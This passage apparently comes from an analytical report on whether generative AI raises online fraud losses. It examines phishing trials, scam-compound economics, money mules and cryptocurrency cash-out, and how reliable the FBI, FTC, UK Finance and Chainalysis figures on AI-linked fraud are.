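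Delivery was easier in these studies than it would be for an offender. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails in batches of ten to avoid spam filters, and the German university told its filter to let the test messages through. When the researchers there tested the filter on their emails, it flagged only one in 3,949. This suggests that the wording would not have triggered the filter, but delivery in a real campaign also depends on the sender's reputation. Heiding and colleagues cite marketers' advice to send no more than about 100 emails from a web domain before filters start to block it. A new domain costs about a dollar, so replacing domains this often adds only about a cent per email, though someone still has to keep setting up new ones.

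None of the trials asked for money, so to estimate profits Heiding and colleagues had to assume what share of clicks would lead to a payment. They valued each payment at $136. They found no credible conversion rate for fraud and borrowed rates from legitimate marketing, between 0.6% and 7.9%. An offender who had to build the AI tool first would break even after emailing about 2,900 people at the highest rate and 54,000 at the lowest. Rates in real campaigns have varied even more. In Storm's pharmacy campaign, 0.27% of visits led to an attempted purchase, while Darcula's operators collected card details from about 7% of clicks.

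The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. That time may be very short for a fake login page, but it is most of the cost of a fraud that depends on conversation. The estimate that AI makes phishing up to fifty times more profitable is therefore a poor guide to the profits from romance-baiting scams. The researchers also warn that the large profits may last only until people and companies adapt.

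The phishing trials give evidence about one term in the loss identity, the share of people who respond. The WhatsApp trial gives some evidence about how many responders would follow an instruction, but installing a free app is a much smaller request than sending someone your savings. An AI that triples clicks could increase losses by much less than a factor of three if the extra people who click are the ones who would back out at the payment page.

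### How far this breaks with earlier tools

Automated conversation arguably differs in kind from earlier crime automation tools, which left conversations with victims to people. To double its conversations, a scam compound has to find, house and guard more people, while an offender who uses AI needs only a larger budget and can work in languages that none of the staff speak. Gressel and colleagues expect the gangs to automate fully eventually, partly because police can raid a building full of workers more easily than they can find software.

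But conversations also need accounts and phone numbers, which don't get cheaper when text does. Suppose a bought identity costs $85 and lasts for ten conversations before the platform closes the account, adding $8.50 to each conversation. Replacing $20 of labour with $0.50 of AI then cuts the full cost of a conversation from $28.50 to $9, which is about threefold rather than fortyfold. If the account lasts for a hundred conversations, the cost falls about fifteenfold. How quickly platforms close scam accounts could therefore matter more than the price of AI, and an offender who starts thirty times as many conversations will presumably attract more complaints.

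Saturation, which Herley also considers, further limits what each offender can gain. In the table above, an offender whose conversations cost $20 each finds 356 victims when one replier in 1,000 would pay. If competition reduces that to one in 10,000, the same offender finds only 66, even if each conversation costs $0.50. Individual offenders could therefore earn less than before AI while ten of them together harm more people than one did, so complaints about falling profits, like those on the forums, are compatible with rising losses.

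Victims will probably also become warier as more people hear about AI scams. The volunteers in the WhatsApp trial accepted weak excuses from the AI, but they had no money at stake and no reason to think a stranger might be a machine. Offenders can respond to suspicion with more convincing evidence, such as the brief face-swapped video calls that compounds already use.

Some potential victims may turn to ordinary chatbots for company instead. One volunteer described talking to the AI partner as "almost addictive", and anyone can now get similar attention from a chatbot that isn't trying to defraud them. Romance scammers on forums have complained of losing targets this way. This report has no other evidence that it happens, and the complaints don't show how many targets were lost or whether they would ever have paid.

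Gangs' demand for labour is probably the best current evidence about whether AI is replacing scam workers. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia might be working under coercion in online scams, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*. The later figure of 300,000 covers a wider area, so it can't be compared with these estimates to give a growth rate. But the migration agency said in July 2026 that gangs were trafficking ever more people into scam centres, as Shelton reports, which is hard to reconcile with software taking over most of the chatting. Gangs may be acquiring more workers because each is worth more when able to answer more people in more languages, so the increase doesn't show that AI has had little effect on victims.

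A clearer sign that software has taken over from human workers would be scammers holding weeks of personal conversation to steal $50 or $100. Large losses in romance-baiting scams will not show this, since those scams were already profitable with human workers.

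## Getting the money out

An offender who has stolen a password or talked someone into paying still has to move the money where nobody can take it back. Banks can reverse many payments once someone reports a fraud, so the offender needs a payment that banks cannot reverse, preferably one that is hard to trace. How difficult this is depends on what the offender has obtained.

| What the offender has | How the money gets out | What can be reversed | Who usually bears the loss |
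|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen bank login | Transfer to a money mule, who sends it on | Often the first transfer, rarely the second | The mule, or a bank if the mule cannot repay |
| Stolen card details | Goods bought and resold, or cash withdrawn | The card charge, but not the goods or cash | The shop or the card issuer |
| A victim willing to make a bank transfer | Transfer to a mule's account | Whatever a bank freezes in time | The victim, unless a refund rule applies |
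| A victim willing to buy cryptocurrency | The victim sends it to the offender | Very little | The victim |

### Why mules were scarcer than passwords

*Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) argues that the need for money mules limited online bank theft far more than passwords did. In the US, Regulation E caps a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers at $50 if the consumer reports the loss promptly, and most banks refund everything. Banks could not afford to do this, the paper reasons, if a password were enough to send money irreversibly and untraceably, because any customer could then move her savings to a hidden account, report a theft and collect a refund. Such transfers must therefore be hard to make.

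Mules, who often believe they are doing a real job, solve this problem for the thief. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2012) gives an example in which a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 and wires $8,100 to the thief. When the fraud is discovered, the bank refunds the victim and reclaims the $9,000 from the mule. The victim loses nothing, and the thief's $8,100 comes from the mule. If the mule cannot pay, a bank bears the loss.

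The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled only one transfer, of slightly less than $10,000. Stolen passwords were more plentiful than mules. Researchers who examined one botnet, Torpig, found 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Florêncio and Herley calculated that emptying all those accounts, at one transfer per mule, would have taken about a third of a million mules a year.

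Phishers' choice of targets supports the argument. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal, while the four largest US investment firms together attracted less than 1% of attacks. One of the four, Fidelity, asked only for a username and password, and by the researchers' figures it held about 100 times as much money as passed through PayPal in a year. But Fidelity mostly held savings, while PayPal existed to let people pay strangers.

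The evidence from prices is weaker. Sellers offered stolen logins for 5% or less of the account balance, which would make sense if emptying the account were the hard part. But Florêncio and Herley point out that nobody had published an observation of an actual sale, and in earlier work they blamed low prices on sellers who cheat their customers. Van Wegberg and colleagues' sales data are better evidence that getting the money out was hard, because cash-out services earned the most.

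If the supply of mules limits how much criminals can steal, a better phishing kit mostly gives them more logins they can't use. Even if AI-written emails tripled the number of stolen consumer bank passwords, the amount of money stolen might barely change. Halving the number of stolen passwords might not reduce losses much either.

The argument covers US consumers only. Krebs objected that small and mid-size businesses were the main victims of bank login theft, as jabenninghoff (2012) recounts in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*. Regulation E does not protect businesses, so they can lose the money themselves. But the need for mules seems to have limited these thefts too. In five cases that Krebs documented, banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million stolen. These publicised cases are not a representative sample, but they show that thieves could get into accounts and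 still fail to keep most of the money.

### When victims send the money themselves

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, provides data to test the argument on later frauds. Reported losses in 2025 were $360 million for account takeovers, in which the offender gets into the victim's account, compared with $3.05 billion for business email compromise and $7.2 billion for cryptocurrency investment fraud. In the latter two, the rightful owner usually makes the payment.

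When the account's owner approves the transfer, much of the difficulty that Florêncio and Herley described disappears. The owner can sign a form, answer the bank's phone call or appear at a branch, and a transfer they approved is not "unauthorised" under Regulation E. The owner in effect does the mule's job of making the irreversible payment, with their own savings.

Business email compromise still requires an account to receive the money. In March 2025, a Missouri victim who was buying a property sent over $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner, also a scam victim, had been told to forward $1 million to Hong Kong. The FBI had the account frozen. A month later, fraudsters tricked a city government in Oregon into sending more than $6 million to the same account, apparently because they had no better one. The receiving bank recognised the problem and alerted the sending bank,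 which recalled the payment.

The FBI calls this procedure the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. FBI staff send the details of a transfer to the receiving bank and ask it to freeze the account, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. In 2025 they did this in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion involved, or 58%. These cases involved a traceable bank transfer and usually a quick complaint, so the rate for fraud in general is much lower. The $679 million equals about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported that year. The procedure covered $65 million in transfers from people aged 60 and over, who reported $7.7 billion in total losses.

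Mules may also have become less scarce. The FBI describes account takeovers in which 50 or more transfers go out at once to different accounts at several banks, so some gangs can evidently assemble dozens of accounts for a single theft. Their need for so many suggests that each account can still take only a small amount before a bank notices.

### Three banks and the spam trade

To accept cards, sellers of spam-advertised goods needed a merchant account at an acquiring bank, which receives the payments and is liable if customers dispute them. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that when the same group traced 76 test purchases in an earlier study, three banks handled payments for the shops behind more than 95% of the spam.

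Banks were a better target than websites. A seller could replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars, but losing a bank could mean weeks without sales. The bank could also keep the money it had held back against disputed payments, sometimes over $1 million.

From late 2011, owners of drug and software brands bought goods from the shops to identify the merchant accounts, then complained to the card networks, which could fine the banks. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 of the programmes that ran such shops, making 429 successful purchases over two years. An account that drew a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days.

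The effect of complaints on sales depended on how thorough the complainants were. One large software company pursued every programme selling counterfeit software and every new account they opened. After a complaint, 6 of 16 software accounts had no working replacement, compared with 8 of 44 accounts that closed without a complaint. Those numbers are too small to prove much, but the sellers' own messages are clearer evidence. One programme told its spammers that it was closing until it found a new bank, and a forum user wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", meaning the trade in counterfeit software.

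Complaints against pharmacies were less systematic, and the pharmacies mostly moved to other banks. Only 4 of the 32 pharmacy accounts that drew a complaint had no working successor, a slightly lower share than among accounts that drew none. Moving still disrupted sales. Some programmes began demanding identity documents to keep out test buyers, and one spammer said that only about 10% of orders were going through. Other programmes disguised drug sales as groceries or cosmetics, or stopped selling the complaining company's products.

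*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang et al., 2015) concludes from cases like this that offenders who buy specialised services come to depend on suppliers that defenders can disrupt. Disruption works best when what it removes is slow and expensive to replace. Twitter disabled several million fake accounts before their sellers could deliver them, but the sellers were back in business within two weeks. Payment accounts were much harder to replace. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that cutting off payments also limited booters.

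A bottleneck of this kind lasts only until offenders find another way to get paid. Sellers of fake antivirus software took card payments and made an estimated $130 million between 2008 and 2010. Their business collapsed in 2011, when banks and police froze the payments and dismantled a botnet that distributed the software. Its main successor was ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. CryptoLocker, the best-known early example, demanded Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers, so its operators did not need a merchant account.

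### How cryptocurrency loosened the limit

Cryptocurrency had been a poor substitute for cards. McCoy and colleagues saw software sellers try Bitcoin without success after losing their merchant accounts, presumably because customers looking for cheap software would not learn to use a new currency. As late as 2015, Thomas and colleagues found that most sellers of cybercrime services preferred ordinary digital payment companies. They also noted that offenders had to convert cryptocurrency into normal money at exchanges, which governments were regulating more tightly.

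Romance-baiting scams overcame victims' reluctance to buy cryptocurrency by presenting it as an investment. The scammer has weeks to explain how to buy it, so the long conversation helps with cash-out as well as persuasion. If AI reduces the work of holding these conversations, it also reduces the work of leading victims to a payment that banks cannot reverse.

Laundering became easier to buy, too. Huione Guarantee, a Cambodian-linked marketplace on Telegram, held the buyer's money until the seller delivered, and many of its sellers offered laundering. Holding the money reduced the problem that Florêncio and Herley had expected to keep criminal markets weak, which was that nobody could enforce a deal. In May 2025, Telegram closed Huione Guarantee's channels, and the US Treasury moved to cut its parent group off from American banks, alleging that the group had laundered at least $4 billion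 since August 2021. Much of the trade moved to similar marketplaces. A large marketplace is the kind of dependency that Thomas and colleagues recommend attacking, but its sellers can move more easily than a pharmacy can find a new bank.

Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.37 billion of reported US losses in 2025, up 22% on 2024, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. The share varies greatly between frauds:

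| Type of fraud, 2025 | Reported losses | Share of losses in complaints mentioning cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | 84% |
| Fake employment | $0.36 billion | 79% |
| Technical or customer support | $2.13 billion | 57% |
| Romance and confidence | $0.93 billion | 42% |
| Government impersonation | $0.80 billion | 35% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | 3% |

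These shares are upper limits on how much money moved this way, because the FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions virtual currency. The contrast is still too large for the labelling to explain. A company's accounts department will pay a supplier by bank transfer but would probably question a request for Bitcoin, so banks can still intervene in business email compromise.

Scammers also take money from victims who do not use cryptocurrency exchanges. Losses through cryptocurrency cash machines rose from $246 million in 2024 to $389 million in 2025, according to CU Times (2026). Other gangs send couriers to collect cash or gold. The FBI received only about 725 complaints about gold couriers in 2025, but the losses averaged $430,000. Sending someone to a victim's door is slow and risky, so gangs that do this probably still find bank transfers difficult.

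### Growth that began before generative AI

Total losses reported to the FBI grew about 57% a year before generative AI, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and about 27% a year after it, reaching $20.9 billion in 2025. ChatGPT was released in the last weeks of 2022. Growth in reported losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud also slowed. Those losses nearly tripled in 2022 alone, from $907 million to $2.57 billion, then took until 2025 to nearly triple again.

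AI may have increased losses despite the slowdown, because growth rates usually fall as a total gets larger, and without AI they might have fallen further. But comparing losses before and after 2022 would overstate AI's effect, because cryptocurrency was already driving growth. Complaints mentioning cryptocurrency accounted for about half of the increase in losses between 2024 and 2025, and 83% of AI-tagged losses in 2025 came from complaints that also mentioned cryptocurrency.

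Frauds that use little cryptocurrency, such as business email compromise, could help separate the effect of better writing from that of cryptocurrency. Business email compromise depends on convincing writing, but losses from it rose only from $2.95 billion in 2023 to $3.05 billion in 2025. If better writing had been enough to increase fraud by itself, these losses should have risen more, although better bank controls may have hidden some of the effect.

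### What AI can do for mules and for banks

AI could help offenders open accounts and recruit and manage mules. Florêncio and Herley relied partly on US banks generally requiring customers to show identification at a branch to open an account. Where banks open accounts online, forged documents and deepfakes may get past the checks. Recruiting mules mostly means writing job adverts and reassuring messages, which chatbots do well.

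Managing mules takes more judgement. Moving money slowly risks discovery, while sending a large sum at once may alert the bank or tempt the mule to keep it. Florêncio and Herley thought managing mules was perhaps harder than stealing passwords. An AI agent could plausibly keep track of hundreds of mules, but the studies of offenders' forums found almost no sign of agents being used this way.

Complaints to the FBI about fake employment are probably a poor measure of mule recruitment, although they include people who launder money in what they think is a job. Complaints rose from 15,443 in 2023 to 24,688 in 2025, but losses rose much faster, from $70 million to $363 million, and most of the losses involved cryptocurrency. Much of the growth therefore probably came from fake jobs that take the worker's own money.

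Banks can use AI too, and they can see money arrive in an account and leave almost at once, which the offender cannot hide. Suppose a mule account handles five transfers before the bank freezes it. If better detection cuts this to two, a gang needs two and a half times as many accounts to move the same amount. AI would have to make recruitment two and a half times as productive to offset this.

Detection also depends on who pays when it fails. Under Regulation E, banks bear the cost of transfers made with stolen passwords, so they have good reason to look for suspicious ones. Britain has extended this incentive to payments that victims approve. Since October 2024, banks there have had to refund most consumers tricked into a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so the receiving bank loses money when it overlooks a mule account. UK banks may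 also delay a suspicious payment by up to 72 hours longer than before.

Delays should work best when the deception is rushed, such as a fake call from the police. They are less promising against a scammer who has spent weeks winning someone's trust. In 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know it was a scam. The bureau estimates that its warnings saved them $226 million, so a credible outsider can still convince victims that they are being deceived. Without such a warning, three days may pass without the victim having any doubts. The British refund rule also gives these victims less protection, because it does not cover a transfer to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange.

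### How tight the limit is now

The difficulty of cashing out still tightly limits how much offenders can steal from consumer bank accounts with stolen passwords. More phishing should add little to these losses unless offenders also find more money mules. Card theft is less constrained because offenders can buy goods with stolen card details or add them to a digital wallet, but card issuers can still cancel cards and block purchases.

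The difficulty of getting the money out moderately limits business email compromise and other frauds that end in a bank transfer. A single account can receive millions of dollars if nobody reports it for a few days, but one prompt complaint can alert every later victim's bank to it. If AI doubled the number of successful deceptions, losses would probably less than double, since the extra payments would need extra accounts and give banks more chances to detect the fraud.

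Getting the money out is the smallest obstacle for investment and romance-baiting scams paid in cryptocurrency. Gangs still have to launder the proceeds, and exchanges can refuse or freeze some transfers, but neither seems to have stopped these frauds from becoming the largest source of reported US losses. If persuading victims becomes cheaper, the difficulty of cashing out might do little to limit the rise in losses from these scams.

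## What the first AI fraud statistics measure

In its report for 2025, the FBI counted for the first time how many online crime complaints mentioned AI. It found 22,364, or 2.2% of all 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.877 billion total. The $893 million is AI-tagged loss, meaning the losses in complaints that mentioned AI, whether or not AI made a difference. A forecast needs the added loss, the part that would not have happened without AI, and no official statistic measures that directly.

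### What the FBI counted

The average AI-tagged complaint reported a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. Most of this gap comes from the mix of frauds, so it is weak evidence that AI makes frauds more lucrative. Investment fraud, where losses averaged $118,500, made up 19% of tagged complaints but only 7% of all complaints. That larger share alone would have raised the tagged average to about $33,600, which accounts for two-thirds of the gap. Without investment fraud, the averages are $14,500 for tagged complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

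Investment fraud accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the tagged losses. That was 7.3% of the $8.6 billion that people reported losing to investment fraud overall. Complaints that also mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $659 million, or 74%, of the tagged losses. The previous section incorrectly gave this share as 83%.

The frauds that people most associate with AI contributed little to the tagged total. The FBI puts losses from "distress" scams, in which a caller may clone the voice of a relative in trouble, at just over $5 million. Even if AI played a part in all of them, these losses would be 0.6% of the total. The breakdown by type is incomplete, however, because 40% of the tagged complaints, involving about $95 million, do not appear under any listed crime type.

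### How a complaint gets the label

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Its analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and can correct the type of crime and the loss amount, but the report describes no test of whether the offender used AI. The label therefore depends mostly on what victims noticed and chose to report.

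Many victims will not have noticed that AI was used, since a well-written email looks the same whether a person or AI wrote it. Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 14% of business email compromise messages in April 2025, but only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about this fraud (0.5%) carry the AI label. At Barracuda's rate, about 3,500 of the complaints would have involved AI-written messages. The comparison is rough because Barracuda counted messages rather than successful frauds, but it suggests that most uses of AI that leave no visible trace go unlabeled.

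People can also mention AI when the offender did not use it. A scammer may promise profits from an AI trading program that does not exist, or a victim may wrongly guess that a caller's voice was cloned. If one complainant in a hundred mentioned AI for such reasons, that would account for about 10,000 tagged complaints, nearly half of all those tagged.

Complaints about copyright and counterfeiting may contain some errors of this kind. Only 63 of them mentioned AI, but they accounted for $10.1 million in claimed losses, 38% of the category's total. Some may have come from people who believe an AI company copied their work, which is a different grievance from fraud.

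The label may also depend on who files the complaint. It appears on 2.7% of complaints from people aged 17 or younger and 1.6% of those from people aged 60 or older. Younger people may encounter more AI, for example in faked images used for blackmail, or they may be quicker to suspect it.

Missed cases make the $893 million too low, false labels make it too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. News reports have tended to allow for only one of these errors. SecureWorld (2026) called the figure "a floor, not a ceiling", which would be true only if nearly all the labels were right. iTnews, in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, described the $632 million in investment losses as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, although the FBI confirmed only that the complaints mentioned AI. The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million and the total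 for investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, but the gap would be the same if most of the unlabelled frauds had not involved AI.

Even perfect labels would not measure the loss added by AI, because a scammer who used AI might have succeeded without it. If half the labels are wrong, none are missing, and one in ten of the real AI frauds would have failed without AI, the added loss is about $45 million. If the labels are right but cover only a tenth of AI frauds, and half of those frauds would have failed without AI, the added loss is about $4.5 billion, a hundred times as much. The FBI's figure is compatible with both. AI could also add losses in cases where the victim dealt only with people, for instance by helping a scam compound recruit and manage staff.

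### How much of the 2025 increase AI could explain

Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion, from $16.6 billion in 2024. The AI-tagged losses equal 21% of that increase. If the labelling were complete, AI's contribution to the increase would be less than 21%, because some of the tagged frauds would have happened anyway and scammers were already using AI in 2024. Nobody can subtract the AI losses from 2024, because the FBI did not collect the label before 2025.

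The labelling is almost certainly incomplete, so AI could account for more than 21% of the increase. For AI to account for all of it, the loss it added would have to be 4.8 times the tagged loss, or about a fifth of all the money reported lost in 2025. That is possible, given that every scam insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT daily. But AI would have to have been decisive in a great many cases, and daily use for translation and drafting doesn't show that it was.

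If mentions of AI were a good guide to what drove the growth in fraud, the types of fraud with the most mentions should have grown fastest.

| Type of fraud | Share of complaints mentioning AI | Share of losses in those complaints | Growth in all losses, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 6.0% | 7.3% | 32% |
| Fake employment | 2.8% | 3.5% | 37% |
| Romance and confidence | 2.7% | 2.0% | 38% |
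| Government impersonation | 0.8% | 0.9% | 97% |
| Business email compromise | 0.5% | 1.0% | 10% |

Losses to government impersonation nearly doubled, but fewer than 1% of those complaints mentioned AI. Perhaps AI contributed little to the growth, or perhaps victims rarely suspect that a short phone call used AI. Either way, we can't tell why this fraud grew from how many complaints were labeled as involving AI.

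By reducing the work of talking to each victim, AI should also make smaller thefts worthwhile, so the average loss should fall as the number of victims rises. Investment fraud fit this pattern in 2025, when complaints rose by 52% and losses by 32%, lowering the average loss from $137,100 to $118,500. But the average was $115,500 in 2023, so the drop may be ordinary year-to-year variation.

The FBI's report for 2026 should allow the first comparison between two years of AI-tagged losses. A large rise will be hard to interpret, because more people will have heard of AI scams and think to mention them. It would be more informative if frauds that depend on long conversations grew much faster than other frauds.

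### Totals that do not separate AI

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects consumer complaints, received 3 million fraud reports for 2025 with losses of $15.9 billion, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). This total cannot be added to the FBI's, because the same victim can report to both agencies. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* gives breakdowns by scam type, payment method and contact method. None of these shows whether AI was involved, so a text message written by AI is counted like any other text message.

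The losses that the FTC recorded rose 27% from $12.5 billion in 2024, close to the 26% rise in those the FBI recorded. Part of the FTC's rise may come from better coverage. *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, in The Spokesman-Review, reports that the agency draws on nearly 180 data sources, and the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) reports that it added 70 during 2025. A new source can add kinds of losses that people were already suffering but that the FTC did not see. An FTC official also attributed some of the rise to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

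An earlier change in the FTC's data looks more like an effect of better persuasion. The number of fraud reports was stable in 2024, but the share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More convincing AI-written messages could have caused this, but so could a change in who reports, since someone who spots a scam and loses nothing has little reason to tell the government. Choosing between these explanations would require information on how each fraud worked.

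UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* compiles confirmed cases from members of the British banking trade body and leaves out failed attempts. Each case is a defrauded card or account, so one person can appear more than once, and the losses include money that banks later recovered. Because the figures don't depend on victims filing reports online, they measure change better than either American total. Their main categories describe the type of fraud and the payment, not the tools the offender used.

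FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reports that criminals stole £1.28 billion in 2025, 4% more than in 2024. Unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen card details, fell 5% to £703.4 million. Authorised fraud, in which the victim makes the payment, rose 19% to £576.4 million. Within that category, investment fraud rose 40% to £221.5 million.

City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* attributes the rise in authorised fraud to AI because two-thirds of the cases began online. But a fraud can begin online without AI. Losses to authorised fraud in 2025 were also slightly below the £583.2 million that the same article reports for 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

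UK Finance reports record lows for losses to impersonation scams and to CEO fraud, in which someone poses as a company's boss to obtain a payment. Cloned voices and deepfake video should help these frauds most. Purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. The records go back only to 2020, and UK Finance credits the lows to banks' spending on prevention, which may have hidden an effect of AI. Still, a 2023 prediction that voice cloning would soon cause a wave of impersonation losses in Britain would have been wrong for the first three years.

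### Do scams that buy AI earn more?

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has published figures that appear to measure AI's effect directly. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a US Senate committee that scams linked to AI vendors took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for other scams.

Chainalysis counts a scam as linked to AI if it can see the scam paying one of the Chinese vendors, often based on Telegram, that sell face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scams buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels. Chainalysis groups those scams, and any that use a free chatbot, with the scams that have no link to AI. It is therefore comparing scams that made traceable payments to these vendors with all other scams, many of which probably used AI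 too.

Larger operations have more money to spend on tools, which could explain the whole difference. Suppose that 100 large scams make $10 million each, 900 small ones make $500,000 each, and AI has no effect on anyone's income. If 40% of the large scams and 5% of the small ones buy AI from a visible vendor, the buyers will average $4.97 million, 4.4 times the $1.12 million average for the others. Large scams also make more payments, which gives Chainalysis more chances to notice one that goes to an AI vendor.

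Other figures in the testimony suggest that selection of this kind is strong. Scams whose operators bought phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams, and the ratio for those whose operators bought social media accounts in bulk was 238. A kit that rents for a few hundred dollars a month is unlikely to multiply a scam's income by 688. If the ratios measured what each tool contributes, AI would be by far the least useful of the three purchases.

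The testimony's figures also give little support for its interpretation that AI makes the larger scams more persuasive. Scams linked to AI vendors had a median income of $4,838 a day and an average of 35.1 incoming transfers a day, compared with $518 and 3.89 for the others. That is about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. This is only a rough check because it divides medians by averages, but the AI-linked scams seem to have received more payments rather than larger ones.

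Chainalysis compared different scam operations, although The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the comparison as "the same operation reaching more people and converting more of them". To measure AI's effect on the same operation, Chainalysis could track how each scam's income changed after its first payment to an AI vendor, and compare that with the change for scams that were the same size and growing at the same rate but did not buy AI. Blockchain records are dated, so this should be feasible. A scam might still buy AI just when it was about to expand for other reasons, but the result would be much more informative than a comparison of averages.

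### How surveys and percentages mislead

Another way to count AI fraud is to ask a sample of people whether it has happened to them. This avoids the problem that most victims never complain, but it creates others, which Florêncio and Herley describe in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. Most people lose nothing to cybercrime and a few lose a great deal, so an estimate for a whole country can depend on one or two answers. In a survey of 1,000 people meant to represent 200 million, each dollar reported adds $200,000 to the national total, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion.

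Understated losses in a survey do not cancel out exaggerated ones, because nobody can report a loss below zero but exaggeration has no limit. The FTC's 2006 identity theft survey excluded two answers from a sample of nearly 5,000. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses, roughly tripling the total.

False reports distort survey estimates more when the crime is rare. Suppose that one adult in 500 loses money to AI-enabled fraud in a year. A survey of 1,000 people should find about two victims. If 1% of the others report such a loss by mistake or make one up, the survey will count about ten more, and about five-sixths of its reported victims will be false. A large official survey, such as the Crime Survey for England and Wales, can reduce the effect of chance by interviewing many more people, but respondents still can't report AI use that they didn't notice.

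Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the mean loss with the median. The further apart they are, the more the total depends on a few people. In an early set of FBI complaints, the mean was $5,580 and the median was $575. The FBI adds up reported losses instead of scaling up survey answers, so its totals avoid the worst of this problem, but a few large losses can still distort the totals for small categories. The FBI's AI section gives no median. It attributes $30 million to business email compromise involving AI, based on 135 complaints. A single loss like the Oregon city's payment of over $6 million could change that total by a fifth, depending on whether the person filing the complaint mentioned AI.

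Some published figures scale up the FBI's numbers to allow for unreported fraud. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". Its estimate for all online crime is 7.1 times the FBI's total, and multiplying the FBI's $893 million in AI-tagged losses by 7.1 gives $6.3 billion, so the figure appears to contain no new information about AI. It includes every error in the FBI's AI label and assumes that victims of AI fraud report as often as other victims. The word "added" is also misleading, because the FBI's total already includes the AI-tagged losses.

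The estimate depends a good deal on the multiplier. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* cites an FTC estimate that Americans lost $196 billion to fraud in one year, nearly 16 times the $12.5 billion reported to the agency for 2024. Applying that multiplier to AI-tagged losses would give $14 billion instead of $6.3 billion.

Security companies more often publish growth rates, which can be large because the starting point was small. One example is the 1,400% in The Next Web's headline, which comes from Chainalysis. Burns Koven's testimony presents it as one year's growth in impersonation scams, apparently measured by the money they received. That is a fifteenfold increase, but the testimony gives no dollar amount for either year.

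Its other figures limit how large the amounts can have been. Chainalysis says that cryptocurrency scams took more than $12 billion in each of the past five years, and it expects the 2025 total to reach about $17 billion as it identifies more scams. The total rose by less than $5 billion, so unless other scams shrank, impersonation scams started at less than about $360 million, or 3% of the total. The testimony also does not say that AI caused the growth. It mentions AI together with text-message phishing services and money laundering networks, while the headline mentions only AI.

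Counts of attempts can mislead in a similar way. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the fraud-detection company BioCatch says that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose 62% in 2025 and phishing attempts rose 140%. In the report itself, losses to authorised fraud rose only 19%. The two sources cover different sets of banks, and BioCatch may have become better at spotting attempts. But if both are roughly right, the average scam attempt took about a quarter less money than the year before, which better defences or saturation would produce.

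An index is even further from a measure of loss. The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) reports that an index by the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs had reached 54 out of 100, which implies about 39 a year earlier. TRM Labs uses the index to rate how established AI is in each type of crime, and calls its use in scams "mature". The 15-point rise is one company's judgement that more offenders use AI, which agrees with the evidence from forums and AI companies but adds little to it. The rise does not mean that offenders committed 40% more crimes with AI or stole 40% more money.

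### Which sources to rely on

A forecast of losses should rely most on sources that count money actually stolen and count it the same way every year. UK Finance does this, so it comes first in the ranking below, although it does not identify which frauds used AI. It wants technology companies to bear more of the cost of fraud, but this affects its commentary more than its counts.

| Rank | Source | What it can support | What it cannot support |
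|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UK Finance | Whether losses to each type of payment fraud rose or fell in Britain | Whether AI was the cause |
| 2 | FBI | How often complainants mention AI, and in which frauds | Added loss, or a firm minimum or maximum for it |
| 3 | FTC | Which scams and payment methods cost US consumers most | Precise growth rates, or anything about AI |
| 4 | Chainalysis | That scams which visibly buy AI tools tend to be large | That AI made them large |
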